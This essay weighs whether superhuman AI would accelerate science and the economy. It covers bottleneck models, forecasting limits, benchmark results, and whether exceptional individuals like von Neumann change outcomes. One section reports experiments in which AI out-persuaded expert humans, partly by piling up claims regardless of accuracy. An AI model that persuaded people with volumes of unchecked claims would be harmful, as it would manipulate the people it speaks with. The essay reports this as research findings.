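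These results depend heavily on θ. With 90 percent of human tasks automated, the ceiling is 58 if θ is −2 and 3,375 if θ is −½. Jones prefers a value of −1, based mainly on *Decoding Teams* (Jones and Ahmadpoor, 2019), a study of teams that covers 24 million research articles and 3.9 million American patents.

Jones and Ahmadpoor gave each researcher an index based on how often others cited their work, adjusted for co-authors. They then looked at how well the indices of a team's members predicted the team's citations. The less-cited members mattered more than the highly cited ones, and a team's impact was typically close to the harmonic mean of its members' indices. Jones reports that θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields they analysed, and about −1 in the median field.

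A team of four researchers who each have an index of 10 has a harmonic mean of 10. If a genius with an index of 100 replaces one of them, the mean rises to 12.9, and even an infinitely good replacement would raise it only to 13.3. A team of four such geniuses has a mean of 100. On these figures, most of a genius's ability is wasted on an ordinary team, and the genius would do far better with equals. Researchers seem to choose teams accordingly, since Jones and Ahmadpoor found that people tend to team up with others whose records resemble their own.

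One reason to be careful with this evidence is that researchers choose their projects as well as their colleagues. A famous professor may leave a routine paper largely to her students and save her best ideas for work with other famous professors. Mixed teams would then have less impact because their projects were less ambitious, rather than because weaker members held them back. Another reason is that citations measure attention from other researchers, which is only loosely related to how much a discovery advances its field.

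A more serious difficulty is that θ in Jones's model describes how *tasks* combine, while the study varied the *people*. Jones acknowledges the difference in a footnote and says that the same analytic principles apply. But a finding about people may not hold for tasks. Suppose a brilliant theorist and a mediocre experimenter write a paper together, and the experiment makes the paper worse. The theorist might have run the experiment better herself, had she had the time and the training. In that case the paper was worse because her time was limited, and the study would count that limit as a bottleneck. An AI that could do both parts wouldn't have that problem if there were enough copies of it. If it could do only the theory, it would be in the same position as the theorist.

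Jones also makes a historical argument that doesn't depend on teams. He asks whether progress exploded when people became vastly better at some important task. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime. His computer does it in a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy hasn't sped up nearly as much, though he admits that the rate of understanding is hard to measure. Telescopes and microscopes vastly extended what people can see, but astronomers still don't know what dark matter is. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved one step of drug design but left many experimental steps as slow as before.

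According to Jones, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁷ over five decades, while the productivity of the whole economy has roughly tripled. Strong bottlenecks would produce this pattern, but so would weak ones if computing had little weight in the economy. Under the geometric mean, which has no ceiling, a 10¹⁷-fold improvement in tasks with 3 percent of the weight would also roughly triple the total. Jones stresses that computers are now everywhere, at work and at home, which makes such a small weight harder to believe. But the two figures alone aren't enough to tell whether θ is below zero.

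Enormous improvement in a widely used cognitive tool does not necessarily bring enormous economic growth. Economists call the usual reason Baumol's cost disease. When producers get very good at making something, its price collapses and people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvement adds less to economic growth. Jones observes that Americans spend more on restaurant meals than on computers, and that restaurants work much as they did fifty years ago. He therefore expects AI to meet bottlenecks both within each field of research and when the results of all the fields combine into an economy.

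People who judge AI by its test scores can easily overlook bottlenecks. An exam score is the arithmetic mean of the marks for each question, so 98 percent looks nearly perfect. But a rocket can fail to reach its destination at all if 2 percent of its systems are broken.

### Thinking and physical work

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) applies a formula of the same family to the whole economy. It divides production into an intelligence sector, which contains the work that people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which contains everything that requires somebody or something to be present. Surgery is therefore physical, however much thought it takes. Each sector has its own workers and capital, and total output combines what the two sectors produce.

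Kording and Marinescu find that if the sectors are complements, the returns to intelligence saturate no matter how fast AI grows. Two inputs are complements if having more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other (θ below zero). Schools, for example, need teachers and classrooms as well as teaching materials. AI could improve the materials, but a teacher still has to present them to a room of children, and at some point better materials stop helping. The harmonic column of the earlier table shows the same limit. With physical output fixed at 1, unlimited intelligence raises the total from 1 to at most 2.

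The ceiling comes from the assumption that the sectors are complements. At θ = 0, output would have no ceiling, and a hundredfold increase in intelligence would raise it tenfold if the sectors had equal weights. Kording and Marinescu take their baseline value of θ from an estimate of how easily manufacturers can substitute machines for workers. That estimate is a plausible proxy, but it concerns a different pair of inputs, and nobody has measured how well a large supply of superhuman intelligence could substitute for physical production.

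An AI researcher and an economist wrote the paper, partly to turn the quarrel between their fields into a disagreement about parameters. They argue that anyone who expects AI to bring explosive growth must believe either that intelligence and physical production are good substitutes or that technology will gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones. The latter has happened before. Film streaming, for example, replaced the physical work of pressing, shipping and renting out discs.

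The ceiling is also a multiple of physical output, so it rises if physical output does. In the model, more intelligence eventually stops helping if the supply of buildings, machines and workers stays the same. A superhuman AI that designed better robots, or factories that were quicker to build, would raise the ceiling. Kording and Marinescu expect that to be slow, because robots have been improving much more slowly than software. If they are right, the physical world limits how fast intelligence can have its effects, but not necessarily how large those effects eventually become.

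### Going round a bottleneck

Amodei similarly expects other factors to limit intelligence severely at first, but expects AI to find more ways around them over time. Of the limits he lists, he treats only physical laws as permanent. Biologists might learn to do in a dish what now requires live animals, engineers might build the larger accelerator that particle physicists need, and better science might make human trials shorter or cheaper.

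This reply fits Jones's model, though he uses the model mainly for a fixed set of tasks. If researchers find a method that makes a step unnecessary, the step no longer takes any time or money, just as if an infinitely productive machine were doing it. In the twelve-month project, making half of the human work unnecessary would therefore raise the ceiling from 2.25 to 9. Researchers can often redesign their work in this way, unlike the workers in Kremer's O-ring model, who can't redesign the shuttle. How much a very intelligent AI could achieve then depends on how many of the slow steps could be avoided by methods nobody has thought of yet.

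Amodei believes biology has many such steps. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique that works across many problems, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. One of his reasons is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise they could use it to edit genes.

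The CRISPR delay is good evidence that the missing ingredient was an idea, since a lack of equipment can't be what delays an experiment nobody has thought of. But the example is a success seen in hindsight, when everyone knows which of the many curiosities in bacteria was worth pursuing. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have faced all of them and might have had to test many. Amodei's tenfold figure is an estimate from experience, and it applies to discoveries rather than treatments. If discoveries came ten times as fast while equally important later steps stayed as slow as before, the harmonic mean would put the overall gain at 1.8. Amodei would object to the assumption that the later steps stay slow, since he thinks the great discoveries speed them up.

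Removing one bottleneck usually exposes another. Asked after his 2026 talk whether AI might help overcome bottlenecks, Jones agreed that it might, and added that everything is the bottleneck until you get really good at it, and then the other things are. He also notes in his paper that new tools can create new work for people. The history of computing fits this pattern, since decades of removing obstacles have not produced an explosion in overall productivity. That history is weaker evidence about a machine that could look for the next obstacle itself, because no earlier research tool could do that.

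### Software and mathematics

Bottlenecks should matter least where all the work happens on a computer. Jones himself says that a superintelligence could seemingly multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking makes up nearly all of the tasks, but might bring only a modest acceleration in drug development or particle physics. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) also expect the returns to AI to differ between fields and between stages of research. They contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where researchers have few anomalies to work from.

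Software is the easier of Jones's two exceptions to test, because companies keep detailed records of who changed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a package of changes to a program that a developer submits for approval, and merging it makes the changes part of the program. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so conditions were about as favourable as they could be.

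He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By the end, the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The typical pull request also got larger, so the increase probably didn't come just from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's target.

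It is less certain how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using the tools. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI caused an increase of about 46 percent. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 and 18 percent, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows as people gain experience with the tools.

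Reviewing the code then became the slow step. The company merges changes after a review, traditionally by another developer. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. This is what we should expect if the bottleneck argument is right, even in a business with no laboratory or clinical trials.

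The company's response fits Amodei's argument better, because within months it had got around the review bottleneck, partly by automating much of the work and partly by doing less of it. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Human reviewers also became less thorough, and the share of pull requests on which one of them commented fell from about 39 to about 21 percent.

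Whether that was a real solution depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't noticeably more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the measures are coarse. He and colleagues point out that they miss some defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. The gain was also uneven, with AI adoption raising output by about 44 percent in newer parts of the code but only about 12 percent in parts from before 2022, a figure too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

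The larger gap is between code and useful products. A company that merges twice as many changes hasn't necessarily made its software twice as good, and He and colleagues say their checks don't show the value of the added code. Someone still has to decide which features are worth building, and customers have to learn about them and want them. Much of this work, though not physical, can go only as fast as people do, and people were also on Amodei's list.

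Mathematics has fewer of these bottlenecks. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language that a computer checks line by line, so they don't have to rely on a human reviewer, and proving a theorem doesn't depend on finding customers. An AI with superhuman ability to prove theorems could therefore come closer to its full effect in mathematics than in almost any other field, although people would still have to find a use for a theorem before it changed anything outside mathematics.

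## What no amount of intelligence can predict or compute

A shortage of laboratories, permits or reviewers can limit what a superhuman AI does, but people can often add more or find a way around the shortage. Some writers think the problems themselves also impose limits, so that even with every resource it needed, the AI would predict elections little better than a skilled human. They give four reasons, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others: the data may not contain the answer, small errors may grow too fast, the computation may take too long, or human thinking may already be close to the best possible.

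### Irreducible error

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI plays chess far better than people do, but they expect it to gain such a lead in few real-world tasks, because human performance in many of them is already close to the irreducible error. For example, they predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

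A common way of scoring forecasts makes the idea precise. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the available evidence supports a probability of p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 70 percent. A perfect reasoner says 70 percent and can expect a score of 0.21. Someone who says 60 percent can expect 0.22, and someone who gives up and says 50 percent can expect 0.25. The perfect reasoner's score is only slightly better than the second forecaster's, and it has saturated, so more intelligence would not improve it.

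The probability a forecaster should assign to an event depends on what evidence the forecaster has. Suppose a question looks like a coin toss, with an expected Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), until somebody reads an obscure document that moves the probability to either 90 or 10 percent. The best expected score is now 0.09. A machine that has read ten thousand documents may therefore be able to reduce errors that people who have read only ten cannot.

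Smith, on Noahpinion, takes the limit seriously because our ability to measure the world is finite. He quotes Clifford Sosin, who writes that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but "doesn't produce new facts". That is true of reasoning alone, but much of the information relevant to an election is already written down, and no human forecaster has time to read it all.

The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The group agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit on accuracy should be at the human level. It argues that someone looking for the limit of forecasting in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits. In 2010 they would have pointed to superforecasters, the small group of unusually accurate people whom the psychologist Philip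 Tetlock identified, and in 2020 to teams of superforecasters. The group adds that evolution did not select humans for accurate probabilistic forecasting.

This history is a good reason to doubt any claim that the current record is the ceiling. It doesn't show how much room for improvement is left, since records also rise slowly as people approach a real limit. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the remaining room "may not be very much". Ordinary forecasters, at least, are well short of the limit. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters distinguished what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

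### Chaos

Even with complete data, prediction can fail because the data are slightly inaccurate. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially as the forecast looks further ahead. If the error starts at ε and grows as e^(λt), where t is time and λ (lambda) is the rate of growth, it reaches the largest tolerable error, Δ, at

T = ln(Δ/ε) / λ

T is how far ahead the forecast is useful. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy divides ε by ten and adds the same amount, ln(10)/λ, to T. If errors double every two days, for example, λ is about 0.35 per day and each tenfold improvement adds 6.6 days.

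| Starting error, as a share of the tolerable error | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 13 days |
| 1/1,000 | 20 days |
| 1/10,000 | 27 days |
| 1/100,000,000 | 53 days |

The measurement in the last row is a million times more precise than the one in the first, but the forecast is only four times as long. Forecasting a year ahead would require a starting error about 10⁵⁵ times smaller than the tolerable error, which no physical instrument could achieve.

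In this model, returns diminish without reaching a limit, because each tenfold improvement still adds 6.6 days. If small errors grow faster than large ones, however, the total gain can be limited. For example, if each tenfold improvement added half as much time as the one before, the gains would be 6.6 days, then 3.3, then 1.7, and their total would never exceed about 13 days.

In both versions, forecasts are limited by how accurately the system can be measured. A more intelligent forecaster with the same instruments could correct mistakes in the model and might work out where an extra instrument would help most, but couldn't recover details that nobody measured. Chaos is therefore a strong argument against an AI being able to foresee the distant future in detail, but a weaker argument against it being able to forecast averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular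 day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

### Steering instead of predicting

Achieving a particular outcome may not require a long forecast. A broom balanced upright on a finger is unstable, and nobody can predict which way it would fall a minute from now, but a child can keep it upright by watching it and moving the finger.

In the system whose errors double every two days, suppose someone measures the state every two days, to within 1 percent of the tolerable error, and pushes it back on course. The error grows to 2 percent before the next correction and never gets larger. Measurements accurate enough for a 13-day forecast are therefore accurate enough to steer the system for as long as the corrections continue.

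Von Neumann seems to have had this idea about the weather. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture from around 1950, in which von Neumann proposed to predict all stable processes and said of the others, "All processes that are unstable we shall control." The wording may be Dyson's. More than seventy years later, people forecast the weather far better than they control it. The argument leaves out that controlling a system requires an intervention strong enough to correct it faster than it drifts, and knowledge of what that intervention does. In politics or a market, other people are also trying to steer the system. Greater intelligence may help to find an intervention, but using it is still subject to the physical and institutional bottlenecks.

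### Problems that take too long to compute

Some problems are hard even when every fact is known exactly. Suppose a company wants the shortest delivery route through a set of cities, and each additional city doubles the work of finding it. Multiplying the computer's speed then only adds to the number of cities it can handle, just as multiplying the precision of measurements only adds to how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle about ten more cities, and one a million times as fast about twenty more.

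The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning against the idea of an AI that rapidly makes itself godlike. He pointed out that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the field is still hard. In Gwern's reconstruction of the general argument, most tasks that matter belong to the hardest classes of computational problem, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving them brings only slightly greater rewards, which have small consequences in the long run. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from these premises but thinks each premise is false or doubtful.

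Proofs that a problem is hard usually apply to methods that must find the exact best answer in the worst case, and practical problems are rarely the worst case. People have solved a route problem with 85,900 cities exactly, which would have been hopeless if each added city had doubled the work. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they had found a route by 2007 that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length, a difference a delivery company would hardly notice. People can also change a problem to make it easier. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can find its way if somebody puts barcodes on the floor.

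Two agents can perform very differently even when they face the same exponential growth. Complexity theory describes how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, and by design it leaves out how fast each agent works. An AI with better methods and a thousand times the hardware could stay well ahead of people on every problem that either can solve, though both would still fail on the largest ones.

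The weakest step in the argument is the one from small advantages to small consequences, because advantages accumulate over repeated contests. If one side has a 55 percent chance of winning each independent round, it has about an 84 percent chance of winning most of 101 rounds, and a more than 99.9 percent chance of winning most of 1,001. With a larger advantage, a few rounds are enough. In Gwern's example, a chess program with a 94 percent chance of winning each game wins about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

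The number of rounds needed rises steeply as the advantage shrinks. If the chance of winning each round is 50.5 percent instead of 55, the advantage is a tenth as large, and it takes about 10,000 rounds instead of 100 to reach the same 84 percent chance of coming out ahead. So compounding helps a trader who places thousands of bets much more than it helps a general who fights one war. It also can't create an advantage where irreducible error leaves none.

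Gwern answers the premise about rewards partly by comparing cats with humans. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, 113 times as many. Gwern thinks each added neuron brought less than the one before, yet the consequences for the planet were enormous. Some of that difference comes from language, culture and the size of the human population rather than from individual brains, so the comparison overstates what extra neurons do for a single mind. Still, diminishing returns to computation did not keep the effects small in this case.

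The complexity argument is strongest for problems where an approximate answer is worthless. A guessed encryption key with 99 percent of its digits right doesn't open the message. Even for these problems, often nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. In December 2026 the blogger TheZvi reported in *AI #197* that American agencies and large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption after advances whose details were still unclear.

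### Chollet's ball

In posts from March 2026, François Chollet argued that intelligence itself has a limit, calling it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, explains the ratio as how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. By this definition, someone who learns a rule from two examples is more intelligent than someone who needs two hundred, and nobody could learn the rule from fewer than some minimum number of examples. Chollet grants that clever people haven't quite reached the optimum, but he thinks they are close enough that further improvement would be marginal.

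If that is right, a perfect learner would learn only a little more than a person from the same experience. A person at 90 percent of the optimum, for example, could learn at most a ninth more. But this limit applies to how much can be learned from a given amount of experience. An AI that learned no more efficiently than a person could still learn far more than any person by taking in more experience.

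Chollet expects machines to have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but argues that people can get most of these from external tools. Towell answers that a notebook stores information but doesn't help anyone think about all of it at once. People can hold about seven items in mind, so they may never notice a pattern that appears only when 500 variables are considered together. His example is AlphaFold. A protein's shape depends on how all its parts interact, and biologists with supercomputers had been trying to predict it for decades.

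AlphaFold is good evidence that human thinking is far from the best approach to some important problems. It does little to refute the ratio, because it learned from a very large collection of known protein structures and may well have got less out of each one than a person would. Chollet could also say that AlphaFold is an external tool, built by people. But if AI systems count as tools, his claim becomes that AI adds little to what people can do with AI, which sets no limit on AI's effects.

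Towell also relies on a theorem that no method is best across all possible problems. A mind that evolved to keep track of companions and use tools might therefore be bad at much else. But the theorem averages over every possible problem, including those with no pattern to find, so we can't use it to judge how close people are to the best possible performance on the problems they care about.

In a more hopeful post on Noahpinion, Smith suggests that some things, perhaps including economies and turbulent air, may follow "cloud laws", regularities that are too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain but that an AI could still use. He points to human language, where researchers looked for simple laws for decades and made little progress before language models learned to write fluently without anyone stating the laws. Groups of people would miss cloud laws too, because their members have to break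 every idea into pieces small enough to communicate.

Language is an imperfect precedent for AI using patterns that people can't state, because people already used language well without being able to state its rules. AlphaFold is a better precedent, because people could neither state the patterns in protein folding nor use them. Smith suggests that economies may also have such patterns, which he calls cloud laws, but it is an open question whether economies are predictable like protein structures or hard to predict like the weather. He also thinks some abilities may be near their ceiling. He writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but would sound like "a fairly smart normal dude" on where to get lunch.

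### Forecasting against the best humans

Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the ceiling can be tested because they made definite predictions. In February 2026, people still forecast better than AI. Metaculus (2026), a platform where people and AI systems forecast real events, projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of ten leading AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for six seasons. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better.

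| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The humans' lead in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but results vary so much between questions that a modest difference in either direction could have gone undetected. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot.

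Other comparisons were more favourable to AI. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. On September 5, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth.

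Each of these results has a weakness. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them, so Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI was being compared with a two-year-old human baseline. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compared tournament successes to "exhibition results" in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), because tournaments are a less stringent test than head-to-head contests.

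Dominus (2026) objected in a forum post that entrants on ForecastBench receive the current market price with each market question. Of the 527 human and AI forecasters on the benchmark in August, none had beaten that price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An entrant who copied the price would therefore have done about as well as the best forecasters, which makes a tie between AI and humans much less informative.

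We would also expect this if the error in market prices were close to the irreducible error. Some AI developers report large profits from betting against those prices. One of the people behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in the history of the prediction market Kalshi. But one such record is weak evidence about how accurate forecasts can get, because the most successful of a great many bettors will have an impressive record even if most of them have no advantage.

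*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their empirical predictions as already falsified or soon to be. It is too early to call their forecasting prediction falsified. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, and by December 2026 the best direct comparison was a tie. We would expect a tie if both sides had reached the ceiling, but also if AI were on its way past the human level. The bots' scores rose from −20 to about zero in roughly a year, which makes the second explanation plausible, but only scores clearly above zero would confirm it.

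De Neufville's account of how the bots work suggests that further gains could come from their research. He rates their judgement below that of people, but an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Research of this kind lowers the best achievable Brier score.

Steering requires predicting what will happen if somebody takes a particular action, which is harder than traditional forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that AI equaled or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that its ability on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, was unproven. AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier, and experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought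 AI still lagged behind top superforecasters on them.

### Persuasion against the best humans

The evidence against a human ceiling is much stronger for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

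The human persuaders had help and incentives to do well. The elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the 56 came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
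|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In persuasion, the AI systems averaged about 13 points, while the highest estimate for any individual human debater was 9.9. Coaching the humans brought no statistically significant improvement, so someone who had seen only their results might have wrongly concluded that persuasion levels off at about 10 points. Hanania risks the same mistake when he infers from human IQs that more intelligence won't help.

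The AI's lead seems to have come from the quantity of text it produced. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims, whether or not they were accurate. The experiment refutes the idea that humans are near the limit of persuasion by text, but it doesn't show that the AI argued more cleverly. The result under the restriction is consistent with Chollet's view that people are already good at the core skill and that machines gain mostly from speed and memory.

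Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own self-interest, not changing their opinion of a policy. The fourth experiment came a little closer to testing that. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. But giving up 21 pence for a good cause is a very small sacrifice, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into handing over their savings or betraying their employer.

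The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders, and no effect on a new donation decision in the charity experiment. A single conversation with a superhuman persuader has only a small lasting effect on opinion. But an AI could talk to the same person every day, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

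## How much exceptional people have changed outcomes

The first premise of the exceptional-minds reply is that in some domains one exceptional mind achieves what no number of average minds can. Von Neumann is the usual proof, but a list of what he achieved doesn't settle the matter, because somebody else might have done the same things a year later. The better measure is his counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without him. For a discovery that others would eventually have made, it is roughly

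counterfactual impact = value per year × years of delay

A discoverer's impact can be estimated from how much sooner the discovery came and how much it mattered to have it during that time. Proving a theorem twenty years early has an impact close to zero if nobody has a use for it in those years, while getting a weapon six months early could have an enormous impact in the last year of a war. This estimate leaves out cases where the first discoverer sends later work in a different direction.

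### Who else could have done von Neumann's work?

In 1928 von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, the starting point of modern game theory. It applies to two-player games with a finite number of strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss. By choosing between strategies at random with the right probabilities, one player can guarantee at least a certain average gain whatever the opponent does, and the other can guarantee an average loss no larger than that same amount. In matching pennies, for example, both players should show heads at random half the time, and then neither can expect to win.

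The French mathematician Émile Borel had been studying the same games since 1921. He thought of choosing moves at random and solved some small cases, but he doubted that every game had such a solution. Without von Neumann, somebody would probably have proved the theorem by about 1950, twenty years late, because the planning methods that George Dantzig and others developed in the late 1940s rest on equivalent mathematics. Much of that delay would have mattered very little, because economists took little notice of the theorem until von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944.

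At Los Alamos, the physicist Seth Neddermeyer proposed in 1943 to set off a plutonium bomb by implosion, using explosives to squeeze the metal from all sides. Few colleagues took him seriously. *Critical Assembly* (1993), a history of the laboratory by Lillian Hoddeson and others, describes how John von Neumann visited that autumn, argued that a much faster implosion was possible, and turned a side project into a serious one. He later helped design the explosive lenses that shaped the blast, an idea from the British physicist James Tuck.

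In the summer of 1944 Los Alamos learned that its simpler design, which fired one piece of metal into another, wouldn't work with plutonium. It would then have turned to implosion even without von Neumann, so he probably saved months rather than years. Those months came at the end of a world war, and the plutonium bomb destroyed Nagasaki in August 1945. But the Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the simpler design, so the United States would have had an atomic bomb that summer without him.

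Von Neumann's third famous contribution is a June 1945 report on a planned computer called the EDVAC. It describes a machine that keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so that people can change the program without rewiring anything. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, the engineers behind the project, had begun planning the machine before von Neumann joined them, and historians still argue over who had which idea. In Britain, Alan Turing had described a theoretical universal computing machine in 1936, and he produced his own detailed design within months of the report. Without von Neumann, the idea would probably have come at most a year or two later.

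Von Neumann's colleague Herman Goldstine circulated the report widely, with only von Neumann's name on it. Lawyers later concluded that circulating it had made its ideas unpatentable, so anyone could build such a machine. That may have been the report's largest effect, and it owed little to von Neumann's intelligence.

Numerical weather prediction was an old idea when von Neumann took it up. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had published a six-hour forecast, calculated by hand, in 1922, but it was wildly wrong. In 1946 von Neumann started a project in Princeton to try again with an electronic computer. He obtained the money and the machine and worked on the numerical methods, while the meteorologist Jule Charney found simpler equations that avoided Richardson's error. Their team made the first successful computer forecasts in 1950, though each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours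 to produce. The historian Kristine Harper, in *Weather by the Numbers* (2008), gives much of the credit to Carl-Gustaf Rossby and a group of Scandinavian meteorologists. Rossby's group in Stockholm was making regular computer forecasts by 1954, a year before the Americans. So without von Neumann, computer forecasting would probably have arrived only a few years later.

All four delays are guesses, but none is very long, which weakens the popular picture of von Neumann as a man who did what nobody else could. The short delays are weaker evidence against the premise itself, because the people who might have replaced him were Borel, Turing, Charney and others like them. Even if one exceptional person can replace another, it doesn't follow that many average people could. Von Neumann was also among the first few people in the world in four different fields.

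### Simultaneous discovery

Others sometimes reached a result before von Neumann did. In 1930 he heard Kurt Gödel announce his first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Within weeks von Neumann had derived a second theorem from it, that no such system can prove its own consistency. He wrote to Gödel, who had already submitted the same result for publication.

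People often make the same discovery independently. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed separately. They argued that discoveries come when a culture has the necessary ingredients, regardless of who is alive. The sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 cases in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He suspected that most discoveries with one discoverer would have had several if the others hadn't stopped once the first published.

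How strongly such lists support inevitability depends on the discoveries they leave out. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. Several people reach for some apples, while no one reaches for others. The table compares this model with Merton's cases.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Hands per apple, out of 1,000 apples |
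|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 368 |
| 1 | Unknown | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

The model fits well, except that more discoveries had six or more discoverers than it predicts, perhaps because some discoveries are easier than others. In the model, where apples stand for discoveries, 632 apples get picked, and 368 of them (58 percent) have only one picker. So there could be hundreds of simultaneous discoveries even if most discoveries depended on one person at the time. Somebody may still find the remaining apples later, but neither list measures how much later.

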